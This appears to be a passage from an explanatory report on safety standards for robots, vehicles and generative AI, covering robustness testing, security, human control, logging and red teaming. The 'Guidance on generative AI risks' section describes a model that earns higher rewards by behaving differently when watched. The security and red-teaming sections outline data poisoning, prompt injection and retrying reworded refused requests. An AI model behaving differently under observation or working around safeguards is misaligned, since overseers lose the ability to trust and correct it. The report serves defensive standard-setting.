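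Neither part mentions AI or learning in its scope. Robots that use them are still covered, because a moving arm poses the same hazards however it is programmed. But the omission leaves developers without a method for showing that a learned program will behave safely. As with the warehouse robot, the practical answer is to limit the arm's speed, force and reach with conventional safety functions.

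ISO/TR 22100-5, a short Technical Report from 2021, explains how to consider machine learning in a risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general machinery standard. It applies only where the AI stays within set limits, and it excludes AI in safety functions, such as a sensor that uses machine learning to stop the machine.

The new edition is more helpful on what counts as a change. The supplier IDEC explains that a robot application now includes the robot, its tool, the objects it handles and the task program. Only a whole application can be approved as "collaborative", meaning safe for people to work beside. The same arm may be safe when it hands over cardboard boxes but dangerous when it hands over knives. If a neural network replaces the task program, it is reasonable to treat retraining as a change to the application and reassess the risk.

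### Mobile and humanoid robots

ISO notes that ISO 10218-1 does not cover the hazards of movement when a robot arm is mounted on a driverless truck, so ISO 3691-4 still applies to the truck. Newer work on mobile robots has focused on getting them to cooperate. ISO 21423, published in 2026, sets common communication requirements for industrial mobile robots from different manufacturers, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Une nouvelle norme ISO permet à des robots mobiles de fabricants différents* (2026). This should help robots avoid each other, but each robot still has to detect warehouse workers on its own because they don't send it messages.

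Humanoid robots are harder to fit into existing standards. Cutting the power usually makes a machine safe, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto someone. To stay safe, it may have to keep balancing, which requires its software to keep running. ISO 10218-1 also excludes consumer products and robots that serve the public, so it doesn't cover a humanoid that does housework.

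Safety standards for humanoid and legged robots are still being developed. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that a guide for the French *Robot Magazine* had examined five ISO texts on the subject and found that none had been published. Sárosi's (2025) review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

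China is moving faster with national standards. Its market regulator recently approved six for humanoid robots, including one on how they perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). A draft government plan proposes at least 100 by 2028, and the government wants companies to be able to deploy robots on a scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Many robots will therefore probably be at work before most of the standards exist. A developer who cannot wait could use ISO 12100 for the risk assessment, apply ISO 10218 where it fits, and keep people out of the robot's reach for everything else.

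### Reusing a component somewhere else

Companies save money by using the same AI component in several products. ISO 26262 allows for this: a supplier can develop a part for an unknown vehicle, provided it states its assumptions and the carmaker checks them. The usual mistake is to carry over the certificate and leave the assumptions behind. Small changes can be enough to invalidate the evidence:

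| Change | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| A car with SMIRK's detector may now drive at 100 km/h | Four seconds is now 111 metres, farther away than any pedestrian required in the training data |
| A lorry maker buys the same detector | The camera is higher, so people look different from those in the training pictures |
| A driverless taxi replaces a car with a driver | Nobody can correct an error, so an ASIL B hazard can become ASIL D |
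| A battery maker buys the charge estimator without its monitor | The network alone now has to prevent overheating |
| A factory moves a robot arm to a new task | The old approval covered the old application |

The third change, removing the driver, is easy to overlook because the software and the road may stay the same. However, much of the original safety case may have depended on the driver.

It may also be unclear who has to redo the work. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that the requirements of ISO 10218-2 apply to the installation, whoever does it. A factory that buys an arm, a gripper and a camera and puts them together itself is therefore responsible for the risk assessment, even if every part came with a certificate, but it may believe that the standard is only for professional installers.

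Before reusing a component, a developer should ask the supplier for the conditions of the original tests: the speeds, lighting, sensor positions, people and objects in the data, and whatever the component relied on to catch its errors. The new hazard analysis can then focus on the differences. Much of the old evidence may still apply, such as the checks on conventional code and the test results for conditions that both products share. If the supplier cannot describe the original conditions, the developer cannot tell which evidence is still valid and should plan to test the component as if it were new.

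## Testing, security, human control and record-keeping

The standards for vehicles and robots don't specify how developers should test a neural network, protect it from attackers, let people stop it or keep records that can be used to explain an accident. ISO and IEC have documents on each of these tasks, but more than half of those below are still drafts, according to the latest records.

| Job | Document | Latest status found |
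|---|---|---|
| Testing | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, overview of AI testing | Published November 2025 |
| | ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, verification and validation | Second final draft, June 2026 |
| | ISO/IEC 24029-2, robustness, formal methods | Published 2023 |
| | ISO/IEC 24029-3, robustness, statistical methods | Enquiry draft, voting closed, June 2026 |
| Security | ISO/IEC 27090, threats to AI systems | Published October 2026 |
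| Control | ISO/IEC TS 8200, controllability | Published April 2024 |
| | ISO/IEC 42105, human oversight | Final draft, June 2026 |
| Records | ISO/IEC 24970, logging | Final draft, June 2026 |
| | ISO/IEC 25870, incident data | Working draft, June 2026 |

### Planning the tests

A developer should begin with TS 42119-2, which applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of general software testing standards to AI (ISO, 2025). Its requirements cover how to run and document tests, and the developer chooses which tests to run based on the system's risks. Much of the rest explains testing specific to AI, such as tests of data quality and of the trained model. A company that already tests its other software under the 29119 series will find most of the documentation familiar.

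TS 42119-3 offers guidance on three ways to complement testing: mathematical proof (formal methods), simulation, and evaluation with benchmarks and statistics. ISO (2025) notes that formal methods can start early in a project, whereas simulation can't start until there is a prototype. As an example of drift, it says that developers have tested driverless cars among human drivers, but the cars will increasingly encounter one another.

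Members voted on a final draft of TS 42119-3 in summer 2025, but it went back to the committee that October. ISO (2026) recorded a second final draft in February 2026.

### A proof and an estimate

ISO/IEC 24029 covers two ways to check a network's robustness: proving it with formal methods and estimating it with statistics.

A toy network receives two numbers from 0 to 1, the brightness of the upper half of a picture (*a*) and of the lower half (*b*). One neuron calculates max(0, *a* + *b*) and the other calculates max(0, *a* − *b*). The score is the first result minus the second, minus 0.3, and the network classifies the picture as containing a person if the score is above zero. If *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, the neurons output 1.0 and 0.2, so the score is 0.5 and the picture is classified as containing a person.

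Suppose each brightness may change by up to 0.1. The first neuron then gives at least 0.8 and the second at most 0.4, so the score cannot fall below 0.1. This proves the network will report a person for every picture within that distance, including those nobody has tried.

If the brightness may change by 0.15, the same calculation gives a lowest score of −0.1 and the proof fails. The network is still right every time, because its true lowest score is 0.2. The calculation underestimates this score because it combines the lowest value of one neuron with the highest value of the other, and no single picture produces both. If the brightness may change by 0.3, the network can fail. A picture with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.1 scores −0.1, and the network misses the person.

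A proof of this kind covers only pictures that differ slightly from one starting picture. If a worker changes from a yellow jacket to a black one, many pixels change by far more than the small fixed amount the proof allows, so it no longer applies. Formal methods are therefore more useful for a network that takes a few sensor readings, such as the battery charge estimator, than for one that takes camera images.

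To estimate the failure rate statistically, a tester could add realistic sensor noise to 2,000 pictures of people. If the network misses 12 of them, the measured failure rate is 0.6%, and the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. This estimate is weaker than a proof, but the method works for large networks and can cover many more conditions.

Under the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), a network counts as robust to a disturbance if its measured failure rate is below a preset threshold. The draft gives no minimum number of tests. A tester who tried 20 pictures and saw no failures would measure a rate of zero, although the true rate could be as high as 14%. The draft does require representative data, and 20 pictures would hardly represent a warehouse, but a developer would do better to compare the threshold with the upper confidence limit for the failure rate.

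The draft's other main demands are:

| Stage | Required | Advised |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Set objectives and measures; justify each threshold | List disturbances by working through the conditions of use |
| Testing | Test disturbances separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations | Keep test data independent of training data |
| Installation | | Check whether new hardware or lower numerical precision changes the results |
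| Use | Retest regularly with representative data, as often as the risk demands | |
| Learning during use | Test on both the old and the new data | |
| Retirement | | Make a final assessment, which can help designers of the next system |

### A test plan for the person detector

In the safer version of the warehouse robot, the network only has to make the robot slow down early. Suppose the company allows the network to miss at most 1% of people in any combination of lighting and clothing. A miss means the robot comes within four metres of someone without slowing down. The company counts encounters rather than pictures, because ten pictures of the same worker are not ten independent tests.

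The table gives the number of encounters for each combination, with the number of misses allowed in brackets.

| | High-visibility jacket | Ordinary clothes | Dark clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright light | 299 (0) | 299 (0) | 473 (1) |
| Dim light | 299 (0) | 473 (1) | 773 (3) |
| Low sun through a loading door | 473 (1) | 473 (1) | 773 (3) |

Passing any of these tests shows with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than 1% of people in those conditions. The harder conditions get bigger tests because the company expects more misses there. A network that misses 0.2% of people is well within the limit, but it would fail a test of 299 encounters 45% of the time, because that test allows no misses. With 773 encounters and three misses allowed, it would pass 93% of the time.

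The whole plan takes 4,335 encounters. A single test with all conditions mixed together would need only 473, but it could hide a serious weakness. If 2% of encounters involved people in dark clothes in dim light, the mixed test would include about nine of them. A network that missed one in ten of these people, and nobody else, would pass about three times out of four.

Splitting the test also has a drawback, because a good network may fail. Suppose the true miss rate is 0.02% in the conditions with 299 encounters, 0.1% in those with 473 and 0.2% in those with 773. The network would then have only about an even chance of passing all nine tests. The company therefore needs to decide in advance what to do after a failure. If it repeats the failed test until the network passes, the 95% confidence is no longer valid. It could instead plan a larger follow-up test with new encounters, or retrain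 the network and start again.

The rest of the plan follows from ISO's draft and from what the company already knows about the network:

1. Stage the encounters with many different people, in warehouses that supplied no training pictures.
2. Add 773 encounters with people who are crouching, because the network often missed them in earlier trials.
3. Photograph the same scenes with a clean lens and a dusty one, in bright light and in dim light. This shows how much harm dust and darkness do separately and together.
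4. Run the tests on the robot's own computer. Engineers often reduce a network's numerical precision to fit a small chip, which can change its answers.
5. Repeat the tests every few months with pictures from customers' sites, against the same limits.

The final report should list the results for each lighting condition separately. If the network misses 0.1% of people in bright light and 0.9% in dim light, a customer with one in ten encounters in dim light will have a miss rate of 0.18%, while a customer with half its encounters in dim light will have a miss rate of 0.5%. ISO treats such a change in the mix of conditions as a robustness concern, even though the network is the same.

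The easiest mistake is to test with data that closely resembles the training data. Suppose a company films in one warehouse, shuffles the pictures and sets a tenth aside for testing. Of two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart, one may be used for training and the other for testing, and the network will do well on the test picture because it was trained on an almost identical one. Even splitting the pictures by day would show only how the network performs in that warehouse. ISO's draft only recommends keeping the training and test data independent, as far as reasonably practical, so a buyer should ask which sites and people appear in both sets.

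### Security

ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats specific to AI, came out on 14 October 2026 (ISO, 2026). It comes from the joint committee's information security subcommittee, SC 27, not SC 42. Software Improvement Group, which contributed to the text, notes in *ISO standards for AI* (2024) that the standard offers only guidance, so no one can be certified for following it. A developer still needs ISO/IEC 27001 for ordinary security, such as control over who can change the training data.

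The standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page on how each works, what damage it can do, and how to detect and reduce it. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090* lists several:

- *Poisoning*, in which an attacker corrupts the training data or the model.
- *Evasion*, in which a specially made input misleads the model.
- *Membership inference and model inversion*, which reveal information about the training data.
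- *Model theft*.
- *Prompt injection*, in which text given to a language model contains hidden instructions.

The robot maker's training data could realistically be poisoned if it pays another firm to label its pictures. Suppose somebody there labels people in orange jackets as pallets in 200 of 20,000 pictures. If the company checks 300 random pictures, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one false label. But if the attacker changes only 20 pictures, the same check will miss all of them about three times out of four. Random checks are therefore good at finding careless labelling but much worse at finding a targeted attack. The company also needs a record of who labelled each picture, and it could have a second firm relabel the pictures of people.

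ISO27001security criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable outsiders and largely ignoring accidents and disloyal employees. It also points out that the standard covers threats that concern an AI system's owner, but not those to people whom someone might use the system to harm. A developer should treat the list as a starting point and add these neglected threats to its own risk assessment. A separate draft, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, covers red teaming.

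### Stopping a system and handing over control

In TS 8200, ISO (2024) defines controllability as the property that lets a person or another system outside the AI intervene in the AI system's functioning. The system must be able to show its state to this controller, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A robot with a stop button does not meet the first requirement if it gives the controller no sign of what it is doing.

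TS 8200 is mainly guidance, although one clause sets requirements, including some for systems that keep learning in use. The guidance recommends that designers decide which states the system must be able to reach, such as "stopped with brakes on", and test whether it reaches them.

ISO distinguishes a safe state from correct operation. An AI system that wrongly blocks a loan has failed, but it is not necessarily in an unsafe state. A robot can also follow its specification exactly and still be dangerous. The worst case is an *out of control state*, an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out instructions, perhaps because the connection has failed. A wireless stop command would not work then, so the robot should brake by itself whenever it loses the signal.

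ISO treats a handover of control as two processes, one in which the new controller takes over the controls and one in which the old controller releases them. The order matters. Suppose a robot meets a blocked aisle and asks a remote operator for help:

1. The robot stops and shows the operator its position, its load and the reason for stopping.
2. The operator takes over the steering and speed, and confirms this.
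3. The robot's route planner releases the same controls. Until then, the robot keeps its brakes on.
4. After driving past the obstacle, the operator stops the robot and hands control back in the same way.

If the planner released control before the operator confirmed, nobody would be in control, but if it never released control, the two could give conflicting commands.

A stop control also has to work in time. If a worker sees a robot heading for a colleague at 2 metres per second, takes one second to react and runs 15 metres to a wall button at 3 metres per second, the robot will travel 12 metres before it starts to brake. If a remote operator takes two seconds to respond, including the video delay, the robot still travels 4 metres and then needs another metre to stop. Neither person could protect someone who steps out 3 metres ahead. People can deal with slower problems, such as a robot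 blocking a fire exit, but the laser scanner has to deal with the fast ones. The company should measure the time from the first sign of danger to a complete stop, with staff who do not know a test is coming.

### How well supervisors catch errors

TS 8200 calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. ISO/IEC 42105 extends TS 8200 with guidance on how people should monitor and control AI systems, which ISO (2025) intends for every type of organisation and every stage of a system's life. Because it is guidance, it will not give auditors a minimum standard for a supervisor's performance, which is a drawback because people often supervise AI systems poorly.

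People overlook things they rarely see. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers search pictures for a target object. When half of the pictures contained a target, the volunteers missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% contained one, they missed 30%. If supervisors behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of an AI system's errors as the system improves and its errors become rarer.

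Boredom and distraction also weaken human oversight. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. US accident investigators named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages.

A company can test how well its supervisors catch errors by planting some. For instance, it can send a remote operator recorded scenes in which the robot failed to detect a person. If the operator catches 24 of 30, the measured rate is 80%, though with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from 61% to 92%. Planting errors also makes errors more frequent, which probably helps keep the operator alert, so the operator will probably catch a smaller share of real errors once the tests stop.

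### What to log

The enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 24970, published as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), requires developers to consider risk when they choose which events to log. Events can come from normal operation (such as a software error), automated monitoring (such as a warning about drift) or people (such as an operator who takes over). Developers must also document the reasons for their choices, the accuracy of any timestamps and what happens when the log's memory is full. The draft recommends, but does not require, timestamping every entry and keeping entries in the order of the events.

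VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises what logs must record, including error codes, severity, the failed operation and any attempt to recover. It adds that companies need not keep every log indefinitely.

Suppose a box falls off a robot's shelf during a hard stop and injures a worker's hand. This entry would let an investigator reconstruct most of the accident:

| Part | Example | Question it answers |
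|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 March 2027, 14:22:07.34, Japan time | In what order did things happen? |
| Source | Robot 417, stopping controller | Which machine and component? |
| Event | Hard stop, high severity | What happened? |
| Versions | Detector 3.2.1; route planner 5.0; settings 88 | Which network and settings were in use? |
| Inputs | Object at 1.48 metres; link to the last 30 seconds of pictures | What could the robot sense? |
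| Output | Person score 0.31; slows down at 0.50 | Did the network recognise the worker? |
| Action | Full braking from 1.9 metres per second | What did the robot do? |
| Control | Automatic, no operator connected | Who was in control? |
| Load | 180 kg; all safety bars closed | Why might something have fallen? |

The network's score was too low to slow the robot down, so the robot was moving at nearly full speed when the scanner stopped it. Braking at 2 metres per second squared, the robot needed 0.9 metres to stop and ended up about 0.6 metres from the worker. The collision protection worked, so the investigator should look at the detector and at how a box got past the closed bars.

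Log entries can easily leave out the model version. CEN-CENELEC's list of possible parts of a log entry includes a timestamp, source, event code, data and severity level, but not the model version, and VDE's summary does not mention it either. Without the version, the company cannot run the same pictures through the same network to check whether the miss happens again. The date does not reliably identify the version, because an update may take a week to reach 1,000 robots, and two versions are in use during that time. The company also has to keep a copy of every version it has released.

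Clocks are another weak point. A robot moving at 1.9 metres per second travels 0.57 metres in 0.3 seconds. If the scanner and camera clocks differ by 0.3 seconds, the investigator might be unable to tell whether the network missed the worker or the worker had not yet come into view.

The robot cannot keep every picture it takes. Ten pictures a second at 100 kilobytes each add up to 86 gigabytes a day, and nearly all of them show employees doing nothing unusual. Overwriting the pictures after 30 seconds unless an event occurs solves the storage problem and most of the privacy problem. But a network that misses somebody will not report an event, so the company should also save the pictures whenever the scanner stops the robot for something the network had not reported.

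### Reporting incidents

Investigators use logs to study an accident, and others learn about it from incident reports. ISO/IEC 25870 will list the information that these reports should contain. The OECD asked SC 42 to turn its framework, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), into an international standard, and work began in July 2025. Garris, the project's editor, gives October 2027 as the target date in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* and says that the working draft has 36 data elements, up from 29 in the OECD's framework, and that the largest group describes the harm.

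The draft defines an AI incident as an event associated with an AI system that "results or can result in harm". This includes near misses, so a box that lands beside a worker counts, as does one that hits somebody. The robot maker has good reason to record both kinds of event, since near misses are usually more common and can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt.

ISO/IEC 25870 will not specify who must report an incident, to whom, or how serious an incident must be to require a report. ISO explained in the original proposal that a report is not meant to prove that the AI caused the incident, which would take further investigation by the appropriate authority. A count of incidents will therefore include some that the AI did not cause, and a company may have more reports than its competitors only because it reports more honestly.

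Developers can use the OECD's framework now. Garris lists compatibility with it as a guiding principle of the new standard, so reports that follow the framework should need little conversion later.

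## Applying the standards to general-purpose and generative models

The maker of the warehouse robot can plan tests, choose log entries and design a stop control because it knows what its network is for. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind the online shop's chatbot, knows much less about how its model will be used, because its customers decide that, often long after its release. Most of the ISO and IEC documents that would help are still drafts.

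### Why intended use is a poor starting point

Most of the standards start from a system's intended use. A company describes what its system is for and who it affects under ISO/IEC 42005, and specifies what a safety function has to do under IEC 61508. The developer of a language model could write "answers questions and follows instructions", but that rules out almost nothing. A hospital, a bank and a school might all build on the same model, and a mistake that is harmless in one could be serious in another.

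Developers of general-purpose models also cannot list every input that matters. While a carmaker can describe the distances, angles and lighting in which its detector has to work, a 20-word prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁸⁰ possible versions. Most are nonsense, but the rest are still too many to list.

The order of the work changes too. The robot maker decides that its network should detect people, then collects pictures of them. A language model's developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text, then finds out what it can do. Some abilities appear even later, when customers write better prompts, fine-tune the model or connect it to tools such as a web browser. An impact assessment can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same.

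Finally, thousands of products can be built on one model. Suppose 2,000 companies use the same model, and each sees one dangerous answer a year. Each company will probably treat its case as bad luck. If they all reported these answers to the supplier, it would receive about 38 reports a week and would know it had a problem.

ISO/IEC 42001 suits general-purpose models better than the product standards do, because its requirements concern the organisation. A developer can assign responsibilities, keep records and review its risks without knowing every use of its model. It still has to decide which risks to look for, and SC 42 is writing documents that should help with that.

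| Document | Subject | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, Amendment 1 | Terms for generative AI | Enquiry draft, voting closed November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 23053, Amendment 1 | Generative AI in the framework for machine learning | Enquiry draft, voting closed, June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Guidance on the risks of generative AI | Committee draft, May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Guidance on red teaming | Preparatory stage, August 2026 |
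| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Requirements and guidance on testing text systems | Preparatory stage, June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 25590 | Guidance on measuring the quality of generated output | Preparatory stage, June 2026 |

### Agreeing on the words

ISO and IEC published 22989 and 23053 in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, so the amendments add vocabulary that the originals lack. In the draft amendment to 22989, ISO/IEC (2025) define a *foundation model* as an AI model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks. The definition sets no minimum size or computing power, so it does not separate the most capable models from small ones.

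The draft also defines *AI alignment* as the effort to make an AI system's use and outcomes fit human values and expectations. *Safety alignment* is the part that puts safeguards into the system and its use. The draft's definition of alignment is broader than that of many researchers, who use the word for the goals a model itself pursues. Under the draft, a simple filter that blocks certain questions could count as safety alignment, so a buyer who reads that a model is "aligned" should ask what the developer did to align it.

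ISO/IEC refer readers to 23053 for more on methods such as self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data. The draft for 22989 consists of definitions and explanations and sets no safety requirements. ISO/IEC registered a second amendment to 22989 in October 2025, three weeks before voting on the first closed.

### Guidance on generative AI risks

TS 25568 began as a Chinese proposal in April 2024, with An Qing of Alibaba as the proposed project leader. China's standards body, SAC, argued in the proposal form, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), that ISO/IEC 23894 lacked objectives and risk sources specific to generative AI and that ISO/IEC 42001 lacked controls for it. It also found no ISO standard that identified who should deal with these risks.

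ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, an early outline, has eight objectives, including accuracy, fairness and resistance to attacks. Starting from objectives is a sensible way to handle unknown uses, because a company can ask what would stop it from meeting each objective without first listing every product.

Two of the objectives cover severe risks. The one on human autonomy includes "uncontrollable model autonomy", and the outline gives the example of a model that learns to earn higher rewards by behaving differently when people are watching. The other is to avoid catastrophic threats from the knowledge a model generates, such as easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or help with hacking. However, the outline's clauses on analysing, treating and controlling these risks were only headings. The committee draft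 presumably fills them in and may have changed the rest.

The outline's division of responsibility is more questionable. For malicious use, it lists the AI provider and regulators but not the developer of the foundation model, on the grounds that malicious users are hard to manage at the level of the model. That is reasonable for spam, since the shop can ban a customer who misuses its chatbot, but much less reasonable for weapons. An attacker who loses access to one product can try the other 1,999, and the shop cannot remove dangerous knowledge from a model it does not control.

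On 24 November 2026, China's market regulator called the project the world's first international standard proposal for governing generative AI, according to 新华网's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026). The regulator said China was writing it with several other countries and that it addressed risks such as deepfakes and model poisoning. The document's title indicates that it will probably contain only guidance.

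### Red teaming and text systems

In red teaming, people or other models attack a system to find its weaknesses. ISO/IEC's *Red teaming*, the catalogue entry for TS 42119-7, describes guidance that applies to any kind of AI and covers choosing objectives and routes of attack, then planning and carrying out the assessment. SC 42 registered the project in April 2025, and DIN's *Red teaming* still listed it as newly approved in August 2026.

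TS 42119-8 is narrower and probably more useful to the shop. Singapore announced it on 20 April 2026, at the start of an SC 42 meeting there (Indiplomacy, 2026). It covers systems that generate text from text prompts and will combine red teaming with *benchmarking*, in which testers compare a system's answers with criteria they set beforehand.

The proposal, ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, limits red teaming to attacks through prompts, leaving out attacks such as data poisoning, which ISO/IEC 27090 covers. It also excludes specific numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts. This conflicts with its aim of making results comparable, because one developer could try 50 prompts and another 50,000, and both could follow the document.

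An attacker can reword a refused request and try again. If a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of getting an answer. A developer who reports "99% refused" should therefore also report how many attempts each tester made. Readers can learn little from the figure about ordinary customers, who are not trying to break the system.

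### Agents

An agent acts on someone's behalf, for example by ordering goods. The shop's chatbot becomes an agent if it can issue refunds by itself, and a wrong answer can then cost money before anyone reads it.

No title in SC 42's June 2026 programme mentions agents, though ISO lists three projects on human-machine teams that may cover some of the same problems. The closest proposal comes from ISO's committee for blockchain and similar technologies. According to ISO (2026), members began voting in August 2026 on whether to start work on a "Governance Framework for Managing Agent Trustworthiness" (ISO/NP 26983), and voting was due to end on 30 October.

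In July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, launched a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents. *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026) describes the group's purpose as keeping agents identifiable and under human control. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) found less direct duplication than one might expect between W3C and IETF, which write many of the technical standards for the web and the internet.

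Much of this work concerns permission. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes login standards. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he argues for human authorisation that others can verify cryptographically. For example, a customer might sign a permission to buy one kettle for at most $40, and the shop would check the signature and the limit before accepting the agent's order.

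This would prevent the agent from buying a television. It would not show that the agent chose a good kettle, or rule out that hidden text on a product page influenced the choice. The FIDO Alliance has an obvious interest in such standards, but the problem is real, and the shop will face it as soon as customers send agents to its site.

### What leading developers do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for severe risks. These frameworks start from what a model can do, which avoids the problem of not knowing how it will be used. The developer tests for a dangerous capability, compares the result with a threshold, and adds safeguards if the model reaches it.

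OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. OpenAI committed to having sufficient safeguards in place before releasing a "High" model, and also during development for a "Critical" one.

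Thresholds written in words are hard to apply. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the relevant threshold, although it had not established that it had.

Those protections included better security for the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. For example, Anthropic limited how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At a limit of one megabyte a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take almost 12 days, which would give the security team time to notice.

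| Task | Developers' frameworks | Closest ISO or IEC documents |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Tests for named dangers, such as help with biological weapons | TS 42119-7 and TS 42119-8, both at an early stage |
| Setting thresholds | The company describes capabilities that trigger safeguards | ISO/IEC 42001 requires risk criteria, which the company writes |
| Protecting weights | Stricter security for more capable models | ISO/IEC 27001 for security management; ISO/IEC 27090 for guidance on model theft |

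The frameworks are far more specific about severe risks than anything from ISO or IEC. But each company writes its own framework, can change it, runs most of the tests and judges the results. ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar weakness. A developer could still combine the two by adopting its framework's thresholds as risk criteria under ISO/IEC 42001. An outside auditor could then ask for evidence that the developer had applied those thresholds before each release.

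### The severe risks one by one

The first item of the Hiroshima code lists seven kinds of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the impact of its AI on people and society, which could cover any of these risks, but it does not require a test or limit for each one. The table shows whether another ISO or IEC document sets a more specific requirement.

| Risk in the Hiroshima code | Specific requirement? | Closest documents |
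|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | None found | TS 25568, draft guidance |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | None found | TS 25568, draft guidance; ISO/IEC 27090 is about attacks on AI, not attacks that use it |
| Harm to health and safety, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure | Yes, for the equipment | IEC 61508 for safety functions; the IEC 62443 series for the security of industrial control systems |
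| Models that copy themselves or train other models | None found | TS 8200 on controllability; TS 25568 on uncontrollable autonomy |
| Bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law | In part | ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy; TS 12791 for bias, but only in classification and regression |
| Threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation | None found for the model | TS 25568, draft guidance |
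| A chain reaction that affects a whole city, community or field of activity | None found | ISO/IEC 42005, general guidance on impacts |

Specific requirements exist mainly for problems that engineers or lawyers had worked on before language models arrived. For example, a power station has to protect its control systems whether the attacker is a person or a model. This requirement helps, but it applies to the power station and doesn't require the developer to change the model.

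ISO 35001, an older standard relevant to biological weapons, sets requirements for managing biological risks in laboratories. These requirements cover how a laboratory controls dangerous material, so they do not address a model that explains how to make the material but does not handle it.

A developer therefore cannot use ISO or IEC certificates as evidence that it has dealt with the first two risks or with self-copying. It needs to run capability tests and let an outsider see the results.

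### Should standards be faster?

ISO/IEC registered the generative AI amendment to 22989, which consists largely of definitions, in October 2023 and opened the committee draft for comment a year later. The next vote took place in autumn 2025. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) gives a publication date of 17 March 2027 for the European edition, more than 40 months after the amendment was registered.

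TS 25568 is also late. SAC planned a committee draft for August 2025, but ISO/IEC did not circulate one until 8 May 2026. If the remaining steps take as long as planned, publication will move from January to about October 2027. Such delays are not unusual. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) extended the schedule for ISO/IEC 42102, its classification of AI methods and capabilities, by nine months over an objection from the United Kingdom.

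ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) concludes that standard-setting procedures that often take 18 to 36 months cannot keep pace with AI agents. It adds that these procedures struggle with questions of value, such as fairness, on which legal systems differ. It also cites an Oxford Martin School study that calls on traditional standards bodies to shift their focus.

One proposal for developing standards faster is to start with better drafts. In 2025, NIST began a pilot project on "zero drafts", in which it collects ideas from the public, writes a preliminary text and gives it to a standards body. The first topics include testing and the documentation of models and datasets. Starting with a draft could save months of initial debate, but the committee still has to comment and vote, so most of the delay would remain.

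Safety institutes and industry groups can publish guidance without the votes that formal standards require. The proposal for TS 42119-8 mentions joint tests by a network of safety institutes in November 2024 and February 2025, as well as free testing tools such as Inspect and Moonshot. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes reports on how its members assess dangerous capabilities. Such documents can appear within months, and their authors have usually tried the methods. However, they come from a much smaller group, and the forum's reports come from the companies whose models the tests are supposed to check.

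The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows which tests work. Singapore's proposal describes current methods as fragmented and inconsistent and treats this as a reason to write a standard, but it could equally be a reason to wait. If a committee chose the wrong test, developers would train their models to pass it, and a law that cited the standard could keep the test in use long after researchers had found a better one. The 2024 outline of TS 25568 shows how quickly a document can become outdated, since it mentions AI agents only in passing, as something that generated content can support.

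Both sides have a point, because they are mostly thinking of different material. Definitions, incident forms and the division of responsibility between supplier and customer change slowly and are of little use until many organisations agree on them. The ordinary process suits them, even if 40 months is too long. Specific tests and thresholds change with every generation of models. A safety institute could publish those with a date and version number, and an International Standard could require developers to use a current set and disclose the results.

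ISO could also use its own quicker route, the Publicly Available Specification. The six-year limit on these documents is too long for a test of a language model, so a specification for such a test would need an earlier review date.

### What the chatbot's maker can use today

The shop knows what its chatbot is for, so it does not have to solve the problem of unknown uses. MIC and METI divide the work similarly. Developers generally handle the model's programming interface and the infrastructure it runs on, while providers such as the shop handle the user interface and the connection to existing business systems.

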